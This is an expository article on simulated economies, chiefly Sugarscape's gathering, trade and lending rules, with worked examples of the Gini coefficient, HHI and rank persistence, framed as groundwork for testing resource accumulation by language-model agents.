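# Simulated economies, from Sugarscape to language-model agent markets, as tests of resource accumulation

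## Simulated economies and the measures of unequal wealth

A simulated economy is a computer program in which agents gather resources, trade them and reinvest some of their gains, while a researcher records who ends up with what. Economists began simulating individual households and firms in the late 1950s, using agents that followed short programmed rules. In much of the work of 2025 and 2026, the agents are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Agents in these programs often start with roughly equal resources and end with very unequal ones, which raises the question of whether AI agents would accumulate resources in the same way if they came to run budgets and businesses on their own. Unequal results in a simulation may or may not be evidence that they would. Judging this requires knowing how the programs work and being careful about what "unequal" means.

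### The parts of an agent-based model

Programs of this type are agent-based models. Each agent acts by its own rule, and the researcher observes the combined result, which is not written into the code. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, list the usual parts. The agents are software objects that each store their own data, such as location and savings. An agent's endowment is what it holds or can do at the start. The environment may be a landscape, a network of contacts or a set of prices. Rules link an agent's situation to its next action, and they can be as broad as "seek greater utility" or as narrow as "cut the price by 5% when stock runs above target". Finally, a clock determines which agents act when.

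The timing of agents' updates can produce a result on its own. Axtell and Farmer recount a case from the early 1990s in which Nowak and May placed simple agents on a grid and had them play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours (a game in which each player gains by cheating, though both do better if neither cheats). Cooperation survived at fairly high levels, but all the agents updated at the same instant. When Huberman and Glance relaxed that assumption, cooperation broke down. Simulated economies have the same weakness. If two agents try to take the same resource, the order in which they act determines who gets it, and an agent that the schedule always favours will become rich.

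A run is one complete simulation. The computer generates a run's random events from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed and starting conditions reproduce the run exactly. Axtell and Farmer treat each run as a small theorem that its starting conditions and rules are sufficient to produce its outcome. Each theorem covers only one case, so researchers repeat the simulation with many seeds to learn how general the outcome is.

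### From a chessboard to language models

The best-known early example models segregation rather than wealth. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling moved two kinds of coins around a chessboard to study how neighbourhoods become divided by colour. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971), every counter stays where it is if enough of its neighbours match and otherwise moves. His simplest version is a line of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order, each of which requires at least half of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind. Axtell and Farmer illustrate that on a 50-by-50 grid, a requirement of only three matching neighbours out of eight still sorts the population into large blocks of one colour, even though no agent seeks that outcome. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from an aggregate pattern. The same caution applies to wealth,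 because a simulation can produce one very rich agent even if none of its agents is greedy.

Epstein and Axtell (1996) simulated the accumulation of wealth in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Their Sugarscape is a grid on which agents with different eyesight and appetites search for sugar, eat some and keep the rest. The distribution of sugar began fairly symmetrical and ended highly skewed. Language-model agents came much later. For *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 1950 to April 2026, kept 737 of 7,836 candidate papers, and sorted them into six levels. The lowest three are agents with fixed rules, agents whose rules adapt, and language-model agents; the higher three add agents that acquire lasting skills, institutions that change, and simulations that researchers keep correcting against live data. Preprints increase sharply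 around 2024 and 2025, nearly all of them in the lowest three levels, while papers in the leading business and economics journals still use rule-based agents. Han and colleagues had language models do most of the sorting and checked doubtful cases by hand, so the exact counts are less reliable than the trend.

### What changes when a language model makes the choices

A rule-following agent makes every choice according to a short programmed rule. A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation and answers with an action. The software around the model, called its harness, writes that description, stores any memory the agent has, and converts the reply into a command the simulation can execute. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) puts both kinds of agent into the same environment, a game of production and attack. All rule-following agents in a run share the same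 explicit numerical preferences for producing and attacking, so any difference between two runs on the same settings comes from those numbers. The language-model agents have no such numbers to look up, so the researcher has to infer their disposition from the prompt and the replies.

In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) had a language model count one agent's similar neighbours in Schelling's model and left everything else unchanged. The grid was 20 by 20 and roughly 80% full. Each neighbour supplied a sentence, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The language model was instructed to like either blue or red, and had to call one of two counting functions for each neighbour. Before the full simulation, they tested four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. The smallest made wrong calls or stalled, the next stalled when given three neighbours to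 classify at once, and the two larger ones passed every check. In the full comparison, they ran each version 20 times for 60 steps. The share of satisfied agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1, with no detectable difference between versions.

That null result is weak because one agent among some 320 moves the share by only about 0.3 percentage points when its own status changes, and the design allowed confidence intervals up to 10 points wide. The task also had a right answer, unlike the question of how much to take. The running times are more informative. The original model took about 2 seconds for its runs and the modified one took 8,917, or some 7 seconds per decision. At that speed, a single run with all 320 agents on a language model would take about 39 hours if the calls were made one after another. Such running times push experimenters towards small groups and few runs, both of which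 make inequality harder to measure. Repeated runs also matter more, because Blando and colleagues expected some variation between identical tests even with the model's randomness setting at zero, so the seed alone may no longer determine the result.

### Small differences, and four outcomes they might produce

Researchers build these economies to find out whether small differences between agents, repeated over many rounds, leave a few agents with most of the resources. The agents may differ in ability, such as how far they see or how well they bargain, or in acquisitive tendency, the disposition to gather more than a task requires. Repetition alone does not produce this concentration. If two agents save everything they gather, and one gathers 5% more in every round, it is 5% richer after ten rounds and after a thousand. If it ends up with most of the wealth, some other process has widened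 the gap, and the interesting work is finding that process.

"Most of the resources in few hands" can mean unequal holdings, lasting ranks or market concentration. Holdings are unequal when some agents have more than others at a given moment. Ranks are lasting when the same agents stay rich or poor over time. An economy can be very unequal at every moment while its rich and poor keep changing places. Market concentration depends on how many sellers there are as well as on how unequal they are. Two firms with half the market each are as equal as a hundred firms with 1% each, but buyers face a very different situation in the two markets.

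Power over others is harder to measure, and none of the formulas below does so. An agent has power to the extent that its choices change what the other agents can do or get. An agent with only 5% of the wealth can shut down trade between two halves of a map if it owns the only bridge between them. A rich agent can do little with its wealth if the rules offer no way to hire, lend, exclude or attack. To test for power, a researcher has to change the agent's behaviour, for example by having it close the bridge, and see how much the others lose. Worries about AI systems that gather resources are mostly about lasting position and power, but simulations most often report the Gini coefficient, which measures neither.

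### The formulas, with one worked example

Let $n$ agents hold $x_1, \dots, x_n$, none of them negative, with total $T$, so that agent $i$ has the share $s_i = x_i/T$.

The Lorenz curve plots the share of total wealth owned by the poorest fraction of agents against the size of that fraction. For the poorest $k$ of $n$ agents, the share is $L(k/n) = (x_{(1)} + \dots + x_{(k)})/T$, where $x_{(i)}$ is the wealth of the $i$-th poorest agent and $T$ is total wealth. If all agents own the same amount, the curve is a straight 45-degree line. If one agent in a large population owns everything, the curve stays at zero until it rises steeply at the end, a shape that the documentation of NetLogo, a programming environment for agent-based models, compares to a backwards "L".

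The Gini coefficient is the area between the 45-degree line and the Lorenz curve, divided by the whole area under the line. Taking every pair of agents once and adding up the differences between their holdings gives the same number:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|}{nT}$$

The top share is the fraction of total wealth held by the $k$ richest agents, $s_{(n)} + \dots + s_{(n-k+1)}$. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of squared shares, $H = s_1^2 + \dots + s_n^2$. Economists apply it to market shares, but it can be calculated for any set of shares. Its inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal holders that would give the same $H$.

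Suppose five agents hold 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

| Holding | Share | Cumulative share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0400 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 |
| Total: 20 | 1.00 | | 0.3250 |

The ten pairs differ by 40 units in all, so the Gini is 40/(5 × 20) = 0.40. The top agent's share is 50%. The HHI is 0.325, and 1/0.325 is about 3.1, so the economy is as concentrated as one with roughly three equal holders. (Competition authorities usually work with percentages and would write 3,250.)

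Five agents who hold 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 also have a Gini of 0.40, and their HHI is 0.333, almost the same as before. But here three agents are tied at the top and two have nothing. Only the top share, 33% against 50%, clearly distinguishes this economy from one in which a single agent owns half. That difference matters most for a question about accumulation, and readers can't see it if a paper reports only the Gini.

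The Gini also depends on which agents are counted. Adding five penniless agents to the first example raises it from 0.40 to 0.70, while the HHI stays at 0.325. If agents in a simulation starve or go bankrupt, the Gini can therefore be quite different depending on whether the researcher includes them. It also matters whether the researcher measures income or wealth. In Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell found that income, meaning one period's harvest minus what the agent eats, was much less skewed than wealth.

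### The same Gini with different agents on top

Rank persistence compares the order of the agents at two dates. If $d_i$ is the number of places by which agent $i$ has moved, and no two agents tie, the usual rank correlation (Spearman's) is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the order has stayed the same and −1 when it has turned upside down.

Two hypothetical economies each have five agents, with holdings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 in every round. In the frozen economy, every agent keeps its rank. In the rotating economy, each agent moves up one rank per round, except the richest, which drops to the bottom. The Gini is 0.40 in both economies in every round, and the top share and HHI are also the same in both. The rank correlation from one round to the next is 1 in the frozen economy. In the rotating one, four agents move one rank and one moves four, so the squared rank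 changes add up to 20 and the correlation is exactly 0. Over five rounds, each agent in the rotating economy holds an average of 4 units, so the Gini of those averages is 0, compared with 0.40 in the frozen economy.

The correlation can mislead if it compares only two dates. The rotating economy returns to its starting order after five rounds, so the correlation between the first round and the sixth is 1, as if nobody had moved. Ruling this out takes readings at several dates. The correlation is also unreliable when there are few agents. With five agents and a completely random reshuffle, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 in one run is little evidence that ranks persist.

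### Why the Gini of a small group stops short of 1

Epstein and Axtell describe the Gini as running from zero, when all hold the same, to one, when a single individual owns everything. That is accurate only for a large population. Let one agent out of $n$ hold the whole total $T$. The $n-1$ pairs that include the owner each differ by $T$, and all other pairs differ by nothing, so

$$G_{\max} = \frac{(n-1)T}{nT} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

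Without debt, the Gini coefficient is highest when one agent owns everything. This maximum is 0.50 for two agents, 0.80 for five and 0.999 for a thousand. It stays below 1 because the owner is also part of the population, and makes up a fifth of it in a group of five. Debt removes this limit, because negative holdings widen the differences between agents while reducing their total wealth. Two agents with −5 and 10 have a Gini of 1.5.

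Multiplying the Gini by $n/(n-1)$ puts groups of different sizes on one scale, provided nobody is in debt, and turns the 0.40 of the worked example into 0.50. The correction matters most when comparing a market of a few language-model firms with a Sugarscape of hundreds of agents. A raw Gini of 0.60 is 80% of the maximum for four firms, but 60% of the maximum for a thousand agents. The HHI has the opposite problem, a minimum of $1/n$, so four firms score 0.25 even if they share the market equally.

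## Gathering: how Sugarscape makes holdings unequal

The first wealth experiment in *Growing Artificial Societies* has no trade, loans or inheritance. Gathering alone more than doubles the Gini coefficient. Because the model has few parts, researchers can estimate how much inequality each one produces, which is much harder when a language model makes the choices.

### The grid and the agents

The edges of the grid join up, so an agent that walks off the right side reappears on the left. Accounts differ on whether the original had 50 or 51 cells on a side. Each cell has a current sugar level and a capacity, the most sugar it can hold. In Runestone Academy's online textbook chapter *Sugarscape*, the layout has two regions with a capacity of 4 units, surrounded by rings with capacities of 3, 2 and 1.

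An agent's vision is the number of cells it can see to the north, south, east and west. Its metabolism is the amount of sugar it eats per tick, or round of simulated time. Both stay fixed for life. The agent also has an age and a stock of sugar with no upper limit. Most of the settings for the wealth experiment come from Quinqueton's *Sugarscape* (2004), a set of lecture slides on the book's second chapter. The range for starting sugar comes from *The Specification of Sugarscape* by Kehoe (2015), who searched the book for every rule and constant.

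| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | 250 agents at all times |
| Vision | 1 to 6 cells |
| Metabolism | 1 to 4 units per tick |
| Starting sugar | 5 to 25 units |
| Lifespan | 60 to 100 ticks |
| Regrowth | 1 unit per cell per tick |

The population of 250 is about what the land can feed. In a Runestone Academy version where agents don't die of old age, the population starts at 400. There is too little sugar for that many, so the number drops quickly, then more slowly, and levels off around 250.

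### One tick

Wilensky's *Sugarscape 3 Wealth Distribution* (2009), a version for NetLogo, goes through a tick in this order:

1. Every cell regains one unit of sugar unless it is already full.
2. An agent compares its own cell with the free cells it can see, and picks the one with the most sugar. If several tie, it picks the nearest.
3. It moves there and takes all the sugar.
4. It pays its metabolism out of its stock.
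5. Its age goes up by one.
6. If it has no sugar left or has passed its maximum age, it dies. A new agent of age 0, with random traits, appears on a random free cell.

The agents take turns in random order, and each one finishes all of its steps before the next begins.

For example, suppose an agent has a vision of 3, a metabolism of 2, a stock of 12 and an age of 30. It emptied its own cell last tick, so that cell now offers 1 unit. The cell one step west offers 3 units, the cell two steps north offers 3, and the cell three steps east offers 4. The agent goes west, because another agent occupies the eastern cell and the western cell is nearer than the northern one. Gathering raises its stock to 15, eating lowers it to 13, and its age becomes 31.

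An emptied cell regrows 1 unit of sugar per tick, so an agent that stays on a peak collects 1 unit per tick instead of the 4 that a full peak cell holds. That is only enough for an agent with the lowest metabolism. To save anything, an agent has to keep moving to cells that have had time to regrow, and other agents compete for those cells.

A dead agent's sugar disappears. The newcomer starts with its own random 5 to 25 units, however rich the agent it replaces.

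### The distribution after a few hundred ticks

According to Quinqueton's slides, the Gini in the book's run rises from 0.230 to 0.503. With 250 agents, these values need no correction for group size. Whole numbers spread evenly between 5 and 25 have a Gini of 0.233, so the starting value reflects how the program hands out sugar at the start, not the landscape.

Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, which replicates the experiment with 250 agents over 500 steps, gives the fullest set of numbers for the shape of the distribution. After about 200 steps, twice the longest lifespan, the distribution hardly changes. A quarter of the agents then hold less than about 10 units, half less than about 20, and three quarters less than about 40. The richest holds more than 150.

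The median of 20 is within the range newcomers start with. Wilensky likewise observes that most agents hold about as much as they were born with and that only a minority are richer than average. So the typical agent has saved almost nothing, and the skew comes from a small group that has saved steadily. An agent that starts with at most 25 units and lives for at most 100 steps must save at least 1.25 units a step on average to exceed 150.

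### Pareto or lognormal?

In *Artificial Societies*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Tyson (1997) reports Epstein's claim that Pareto's law of wealth held in run after run of Sugarscape. The claim is right if "Pareto's law" just means many poor agents and a few rich ones. The notes to a more loosely related model in the NetLogo library use the name in that sense.

The strict meaning is more demanding. As Boghosian (2012), in *The Kinetics of Wealth and the Origin of the Pareto Law*, defines it, the fraction of people with more than $w$ is

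$$A(w) = \left(\frac{w_{\min}}{w}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for all wealth above a minimum $w_{\min}$. Every doubling of $w$ then reduces the number of people above it by the same factor, $2^\alpha$.

Runestone Academy's numbers fail this test. Two thirds of the agents with more than 10 units have more than 20, but only half of those with more than 20 have more than 40. If each further doubling also left half, about 17 of the 250 agents would hold more than 150 units and the richest would have around 2,500. A power law with a steeper slope might still begin somewhere above 40, but the rules cap wealth, and a true Pareto tail has no upper limit. No cell yields more than 4 units, no agent eats less than 1, and no agent lives much past 100 ticks, so even a perfectly lucky agent can't end up with much more than 25 + 3 × 100 = 325.

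A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve, fits better. The quartiles of 10, 20 and 40 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as a lognormal requires, and Runestone Academy finds that the whole distribution looks roughly like a bell curve on that scale, except that the right tail is cut short. A full lognormal with these quartiles would probably give the richest of 250 agents a wealth of over 300. Its Gini would be about 0.53, and a shorter tail would lower that towards the 0.503 of the book's run. However, three rounded quartiles are weak evidence for any exact curve. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (2018), a review, also reports that the distribution does not perfectly follow a Pareto law.

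### Vision, metabolism, birthplace and luck

Epstein and Axtell write in a footnote that agents with above-average wealth often have both high vision and low metabolism. They add that to be among the very richest, an agent must also be born high on the sugarscape and live long.

Metabolism directly affects how much sugar an agent saves. On the same harvest, an agent that eats 1 unit per tick saves 3 more units per tick than one that eats 4. Vision affects savings indirectly, by helping an agent find richer cells, and it helps less if the agent starts on a peak. In Runestone Academy's replication, agents with low vision tend to get stuck on plateaus, where all the cells in view look alike, and wander at random until they are close enough to see richer ground.

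The effect is easiest to see when sugar grows back faster. *Complex Systems-Sugarscape*, the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science's documentation of a University of Leicester version, suggests raising regrowth to 4 units, so that every cell refills in a single tick. Agents then line up along the borders between the rings. An agent that cannot see a richer ring has no reason to move, and some of those on the poorest ground starve.

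The same agents and rules can also produce different amounts of inequality when the sugar is laid out differently. *Space Matters* (Raimbault, Cottineau and colleagues, 2018) replaced Sugarscape's usual starting layout with computer-generated grids of 50 by 50 cells. Every grid had the same total amount of sugar, but some spread it around one centre and others around several. The layout had a significant effect on the model's results, in some cases a larger one than changing its ordinary parameters.

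Some of the inequality comes from luck. The program randomly sets each agent's birthplace, starting sugar and lifespan, as well as the order of moves, which determines who reaches a contested cell first. Two agents with the same vision and metabolism can therefore end up with very different amounts of sugar.

Starvation removes the agents with the worst traits. In a run where no newcomers replace the dead, average vision rises from 3.5 to 4.1 and average metabolism falls from 2.5 to 1.8, according to Quinqueton. The survivors are more alike in ability than the starting population. In the wealth experiment, agents with random traits replace the dead, so poorly equipped newcomers keep arriving at the bottom of the distribution.

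### The effect of age

Agents also differ in how long they have been saving. Suppose two agents both harvest 4 units of sugar a tick, a generous figure, and have metabolisms of 1 and 3, so they save 3 units and 1 unit a tick. Their savings at two ages, not counting their starting sugar, are as follows:

| | Age 10 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism 1 | 30 | 240 |
| Metabolism 3 | 10 | 80 |

At any given age, the agent with the lower metabolism is three times as rich as the one with the higher metabolism. But an agent of 80 is eight times as rich as an agent of 10 with the same ability. The old agent with the higher metabolism has 80 units, while the young agent with the lower metabolism has only 30. If these four agents were the whole population, the Gini would be 0.51. If they were all the same age, it would be 0.25.

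A small calculation extends this to a full population. Suppose that every agent saves the same amount per tick, that nobody starves and that starting sugar is negligible. Wealth is then proportional to age, so the Gini of wealth is equal to the Gini of ages. With lifespans spread evenly between 60 and 100, and after enough deaths and births to mix the ages, the share of living agents older than $a$ is

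$$S(a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{a}{80} & a \le 60 \\[2ex] \dfrac{(100-a)^2}{6400} & 60 < a \le 100 \end{cases}$$

and the Gini is

$$G = 1 - \frac{\int_0^{100} S(a)^2\,da}{\int_0^{100} S(a)\,da} = 1 - \frac{26.75}{40.83} \approx 0.34$$

These agents differ only in their dates of birth and death. If half of them save 1 unit a tick and the other half save 3, at all ages, the Gini rises to 0.45. Adding starting sugar would lower these figures and a wider spread of savings would raise them, so they are only a rough guide to the 0.503 in the book's run. Still, age and one simple difference in ability are enough to produce most of that inequality.

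The agents in the calculation above never interact, so a Gini of 0.45 doesn't require competition for cells, though competition certainly affects how much each agent in Sugarscape saves. This is a problem for the common reading that the inequality results from interaction among the agents. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* draws that conclusion after correctly pointing out that the inequality survives changes in metabolism and in starting sugar.

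The age effect takes time to appear. All the agents begin at age 0 and none die of old age until after tick 60, so a run that stops at tick 50 would compare agents of nearly the same age. The age effect also explains why Epstein and Axtell found income less skewed than wealth. In the example, the agents aged 10 and 80 with a metabolism of 1 both have an income of 3 units a tick, and the older one is wealthier only because it has accumulated that income for 70 more ticks. In the University of Leicester's version, agents past the age of reproduction also often hold most of the wealth, although that observation comes from settings in which agents have children.

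In this version of Sugarscape, old age also keeps any agent from having a lasting position at the top, which the Gini coefficient doesn't measure. Every agent alive at tick 200 is dead soon after tick 300, and its sugar disappears with it. The set of rich agents turns over completely every hundred ticks or so, while the level of inequality stays about the same.

### Gathering without a wish for wealth

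Sugarscape agents choose where to move by comparing the sugar in the cells they can see, regardless of how much they already have. Two agents with the same vision would choose the same move from the same cell, even if one had 5 units of sugar and the other had 240. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman, 2023) calls the agents inherently greedy and says their sole aim is to live as long as possible, but both descriptions are interpretations of a movement rule that contains neither greed nor an aim.

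All the agents take more than they need. An agent with a metabolism of 1, an age of 80 and 240 units in stock can use at most about 20 of them before it dies, yet it still empties the richest cell in view every tick. The rule is acquisitive in that sense, but every agent follows it, so differences in acquisitiveness cannot explain why one agent ends with 240 units and another with 10. Schelling's caution about inferring motives from an aggregate pattern applies here, and a Gini coefficient of 0.5 among AI agents in a similar gathering task would be weak evidence of greed.

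A researcher who wants to study acquisitiveness has to change the harvesting rule. In a footnote on pollution, Epstein and Axtell consider a rule under which agents would harvest only half of the sugar beyond their needs. In *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies*, Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues (2021) programmed a version with 50 agents in which each agent takes only what it needs once the Gini coefficient passes a threshold. An agent that takes only what it eats saves nothing, whatever its vision or metabolism, so a rule like this stops gaps in holdings from growing.

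Savings also earn nothing. A stock of 240 units doesn't improve an agent's vision, lower its metabolism or reserve a cell for it. If agent $i$ starts with $e_i$ and saves $s_i$ per tick, its wealth after $t$ ticks is

$$x_i(t) = e_i + s_i t$$

An agent's share of the total therefore approaches $s_i / \sum_j s_j$. In the version without old age, agents that survive the first hundred ticks are likely to live forever, and Runestone Academy notes that their stockpiles grow without bound. The ratios between the stockpiles still settle, and changing them further would require reinvestment, which this model lacks.

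Savings only protect an agent from starvation. An agent with a metabolism of 2 can go 20 ticks without finding food if it has saved 40 units, but only two ticks if it has saved 4. Wealth therefore helps an agent live out its full lifespan and keep saving. This weak feedback from wealth to more wealth stops once an agent has enough to survive any likely shortage.

### The replication record

People have rebuilt Sugarscape many times, partly out of necessity. The University of Bologna's *Computer code for the models of Growing Artificial Societies* reports that the Brookings Institution, where Epstein and Axtell developed the model, did not have the original code on its site for many years. An early version for the simulation toolkit Ascape survives in another researcher's collection. Replicators also tried to reconstruct the map by extracting each cell's capacity from an image of the terrain,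 according to lecture notes in American University's *Sugarscape*, which instead use the map file that comes with NetLogo.

A missing map is easy to overlook. One user who downloaded Wilensky's program without its map file gave every cell the same amount of sugar and reported that the model seemed to work fine. The program presumably ran, but with sugar spread evenly, no agent could be born on a sugar peak.

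Most people who replicate Sugarscape claim to reproduce its general patterns more than its exact numbers. CoMSES Net's entry for *SugarscapeCW 1.1.0*, for example, describes its results as qualitatively similar to the book's in most cases, if not numerically indistinguishable. Axelrod, Epstein and Cohen worked with others on a stricter test, which they called docking, to check whether two separately built models can produce the same results. But they tried it on Sugarscape and a model of how culture spreads, so it doesn't bear on the wealth distribution.

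Kehoe's formal specification shows why exact agreement is hard to reach. He rewrote the rules in Z, a mathematical notation for describing software, and found several points that the book leaves open or mentions only in passing. The movement rule does not specify when an agent's metabolism uses up sugar. The replacement rule relies on agents dying, but there is no separate death rule. It is also unclear whether a new agent eats the sugar on the cell where it appears. The starting sugar of 5 to 25 units is in the book's text but missing from its list of rules.

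Such details can decide whether an agent lives. Suppose an agent has 3 units, a metabolism of 3 and a cell with 4 units within reach. If it harvests first, it ends the tick with 4. If it consumes first, and the program checks for deaths before the agent moves, it drops to zero and starves. Published versions also use different thresholds for death. Wilensky removes an agent whose stock reaches zero, while Runestone Academy removes it only when the stock is negative.

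Kehoe chose answers to some of these questions. In his version, agents use up sugar for metabolism at the start of the tick, an explicit rule removes those who are out of sugar or at their maximum age, and newcomers do not eat on arrival, though he accepts the opposite reading as equally valid. But his specification stores sugar as a whole number that cannot go below zero and removes agents whose stock is exactly zero, so it has no valid next state for an agent with 2 units of sugar and a metabolism of 3.

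Epstein and Axtell's program moved one agent at a time, so two agents never competed for the same cell at the same moment. They noted that simultaneous movement would need an extra rule for such clashes. Kehoe wrote both a simultaneous and a one-at-a-time version, and pointed out that nobody knew how far their results would diverge in a model this complex. He deliberately set no rule for clashes, so a programmer could let the richer agent win every time and still comply with his specification. Savings would then have an advantage that they never had in the original.

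## Trade, loans and inheritance between rule-following agents

In the gathering economy, sugar never passes from one agent to another. Epstein and Axtell later added rules that let neighbours barter, agents with spare sugar lend it, and parents leave their savings to their children. These rules change both how much agents hold and which agents are alive when a researcher calculates the Gini coefficient, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

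### Spice and the price of sugar

Barter needs a second good, which Epstein and Axtell called spice. Agents harvest it as they do sugar, have a separate metabolism for it, and die if they run out of either good. In the Leicester version from the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science, the spice map is a mirror image of the sugar map, so the peaks of the two goods lie in different corners.

Mesa's *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*, an example program for a Python modelling library, implements the book's trading rules. An agent with $x$ units of sugar and $y$ of spice, and metabolisms $m_x$ and $m_y$, has the welfare

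$$W = x^{m_x/(m_x+m_y)}\; y^{m_y/(m_x+m_y)}$$

In the model with both sugar and spice, agents move to the free cell in view that would raise their welfare most, so an agent with plenty of sugar heads for spice. In the sugar-only model, an agent's stock had no effect on where it went.

The marginal rate of substitution is the amount of spice an agent would give for one more unit of sugar, for small exchanges:

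$$R = \frac{y/m_y}{x/m_x}$$

The numerator is the number of ticks the agent's spice would last, and the denominator is the number of ticks its sugar would last. An agent with enough spice for 16 ticks and enough sugar for 4 has a rate of 4. Two agents trade as follows:

1. They compare their rates. If the rates are equal, they don't trade.
2. The agent with the higher rate buys sugar and pays in spice.
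3. The price, in spice per unit of sugar, is the geometric mean of the two rates, $p = \sqrt{R_A R_B}$.
4. If $p$ is at least 1, one unit of sugar changes hands for $p$ units of spice. Otherwise, $1/p$ units of sugar change hands for one unit of spice.
5. The exchange goes ahead only if it raises both agents' welfare and doesn't push the buyer's rate below the seller's. The agents then start again with their new rates.

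Suppose all metabolisms are 1. Agent A holds 4 sugar and 16 spice, and agent B holds 9 of each. Their marginal rates of substitution are 4 and 1, so the price is the geometric mean, 2 spice per sugar.

| | A: sugar, spice | A's rate | A's welfare | B: sugar, spice | B's rate | B's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4, 16 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 9, 9 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| After one exchange, at 2.00 | 5, 14 | 2.80 | 8.37 | 8, 11 | 1.38 | 9.38 |
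| After another, at 1.96 | 6, 12.04 | 2.01 | 8.50 | 7, 12.96 | 1.85 | 9.53 |

The agents stop here because another exchange would make both worse off. In Mesa's program they would stop one exchange earlier, because the code rounds prices down to whole units. At a price of 1 instead of 1.96, the last exchange would lower B's welfare from 9.38 to 9.17, so the program blocks it. Rounding can therefore leave agents with the same preferences worse off than they needed to be.

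### More survivors, and prices near equilibrium

In *Growing Artificial Societies*, trade raises the carrying capacity, the number of agents the land can support. Kremer-Herman and Ankur Gupta put the increase in the book's data at 10% to 25%, for lending as well as for trade. Trade helps because without it, an agent on a sugar peak can pile up sugar and still die for lack of spice, especially if it can't see far enough to find any.

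Replications disagree about this result. The University of Leicester version supports about 115 agents without trade and 130 with it, an increase of 13%. But Kremer-Herman and Gupta found no random seed that produced the effect in their own program. They point out that the book doesn't document its starting configurations, so different settings could explain their failure to reproduce the effect as easily as a fault in the original result.

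Trade made a larger difference when the Centre for Interdisciplinary Science combined it with reproduction and old age. All the agents in that experiment started at age 0, so the whole first generation died between ticks 60 and 100. Without trade, the population crashed in about four runs out of five and usually died out soon afterwards. With trade, the population came close to extinction about as often, but it recovered and grew well beyond its initial 500 agents.

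When agents lived forever and had fixed preferences, their prices settled near the general equilibrium price, at which the total amount agents want to buy equals the total amount they want to sell. However, Epstein and Axtell found that agents traded less than they would in that equilibrium, because each could deal only with its immediate neighbours. They could all have been better off if they had been able to coordinate over longer distances.

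A standard argument for free markets rests on the first welfare theorem, which states that in a competitive equilibrium, no reallocation of goods can help one person without harming another. The theorem doesn't apply to a market that never reaches such an equilibrium. When Epstein and Axtell gave their agents finite lives and changing preferences, prices varied more and the average price drifted roughly like a random walk.

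Trade also made wealth more skewed. Epstein and Axtell describe this as a tradeoff between economic equality and economic performance, although in their introduction they limit the claim to "some circumstances". They also observed that agents with identical endowments and preferences ended up with different levels of welfare, which they call horizontal inequality.

### How exchange that helps both sides can widen inequality

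The obvious suspect is the price, since a bargain can help both sides and still give most of the benefit to the richer one. But Sugarscape's price rule has no such bias when each agent needs sugar and spice equally. Welfare is then $\sqrt{xy}$ and the rate is $y/x$. If A buys a very small amount of sugar, $dx$, from B at the geometric mean price, both gains come to

$$dW_A = dW_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{R_A} - \sqrt{R_B}\right)dx$$

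When two agents gain equally from an exchange, the gain is a larger percentage for the poorer one, so the relative gap between them narrows slightly. In the worked example, the first exchange adds 0.37 to A's welfare and 0.38 to B's. When the agents' metabolisms differ, either one can gain more.

The exchange also transfers no wealth at the price the agents agree on. At 2 spice per sugar, A's goods are worth 24 spice and B's are worth 27, both before and after the first exchange. Kremer-Herman and Gupta therefore call trade in the original model always fair, with no profit for anyone. That is true of a single exchange, but an agent can profit by buying from one neighbour and selling to another at a higher price.

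Inequality can still grow because agents have different opportunities to trade. Suppose C starts with the same 4 sugar and 16 spice as A but has no neighbour. C's welfare stays at 8.00, while A's rises to 8.50 through trade with B. The Gini of welfare for the three agents rises from 0.027 to 0.039, though no one is worse off. Another agent, D, also starts out identical to A but stands next to an agent with 40 sugar and 90 spice. They trade at a price of 3, and D stops after one exchange with a welfare of 8.06. A, C and D end up with different welfare only because of where they stood, which is a small case of horizontal inequality.

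Trade can also stretch the top of the wealth distribution over time. An agent on a sugar peak can stay there and buy spice from its neighbours instead of leaving or dying. It keeps saving, and its large stock of sugar, which would have disappeared if it had died, stays in the wealth data. Trade also adds to the bottom of the distribution by saving agents that have almost nothing and were about to starve.

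Trade concentrates wealth differently in some other models. In *A Trade-Investment Model for Distribution of Wealth*, agents are equally likely to gain or lose from each transaction, and the typical amount at stake depends on the poorer trader's wealth. A loss is therefore a smaller fraction of the richer trader's wealth, and over many transactions a huge gap develops without any exploitation. This mechanism can't explain Sugarscape's result, because Sugarscape agents reject any exchange that would lower their welfare.

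With two goods, the result also depends on how the researcher measures wealth. If wealth is the total number of units, A starts with 20 and B with 18, and one exchange leaves them equal at 19 each, even though B still has higher welfare.

### Loans and the hierarchy of lenders

Agents in Sugarscape borrow in order to have children, which requires a minimum amount of sugar. Kehoe's specification contains the full rule:

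1. An agent too old to have children can lend up to half of its wealth. A fertile agent can lend whatever it has beyond the amount a child requires.
2. A fertile agent with too little sugar for a child can borrow, provided it has enough income to be creditworthy.
3. If a lender and a borrower are neighbours, they agree a loan for a fixed number of ticks at a fixed interest rate.
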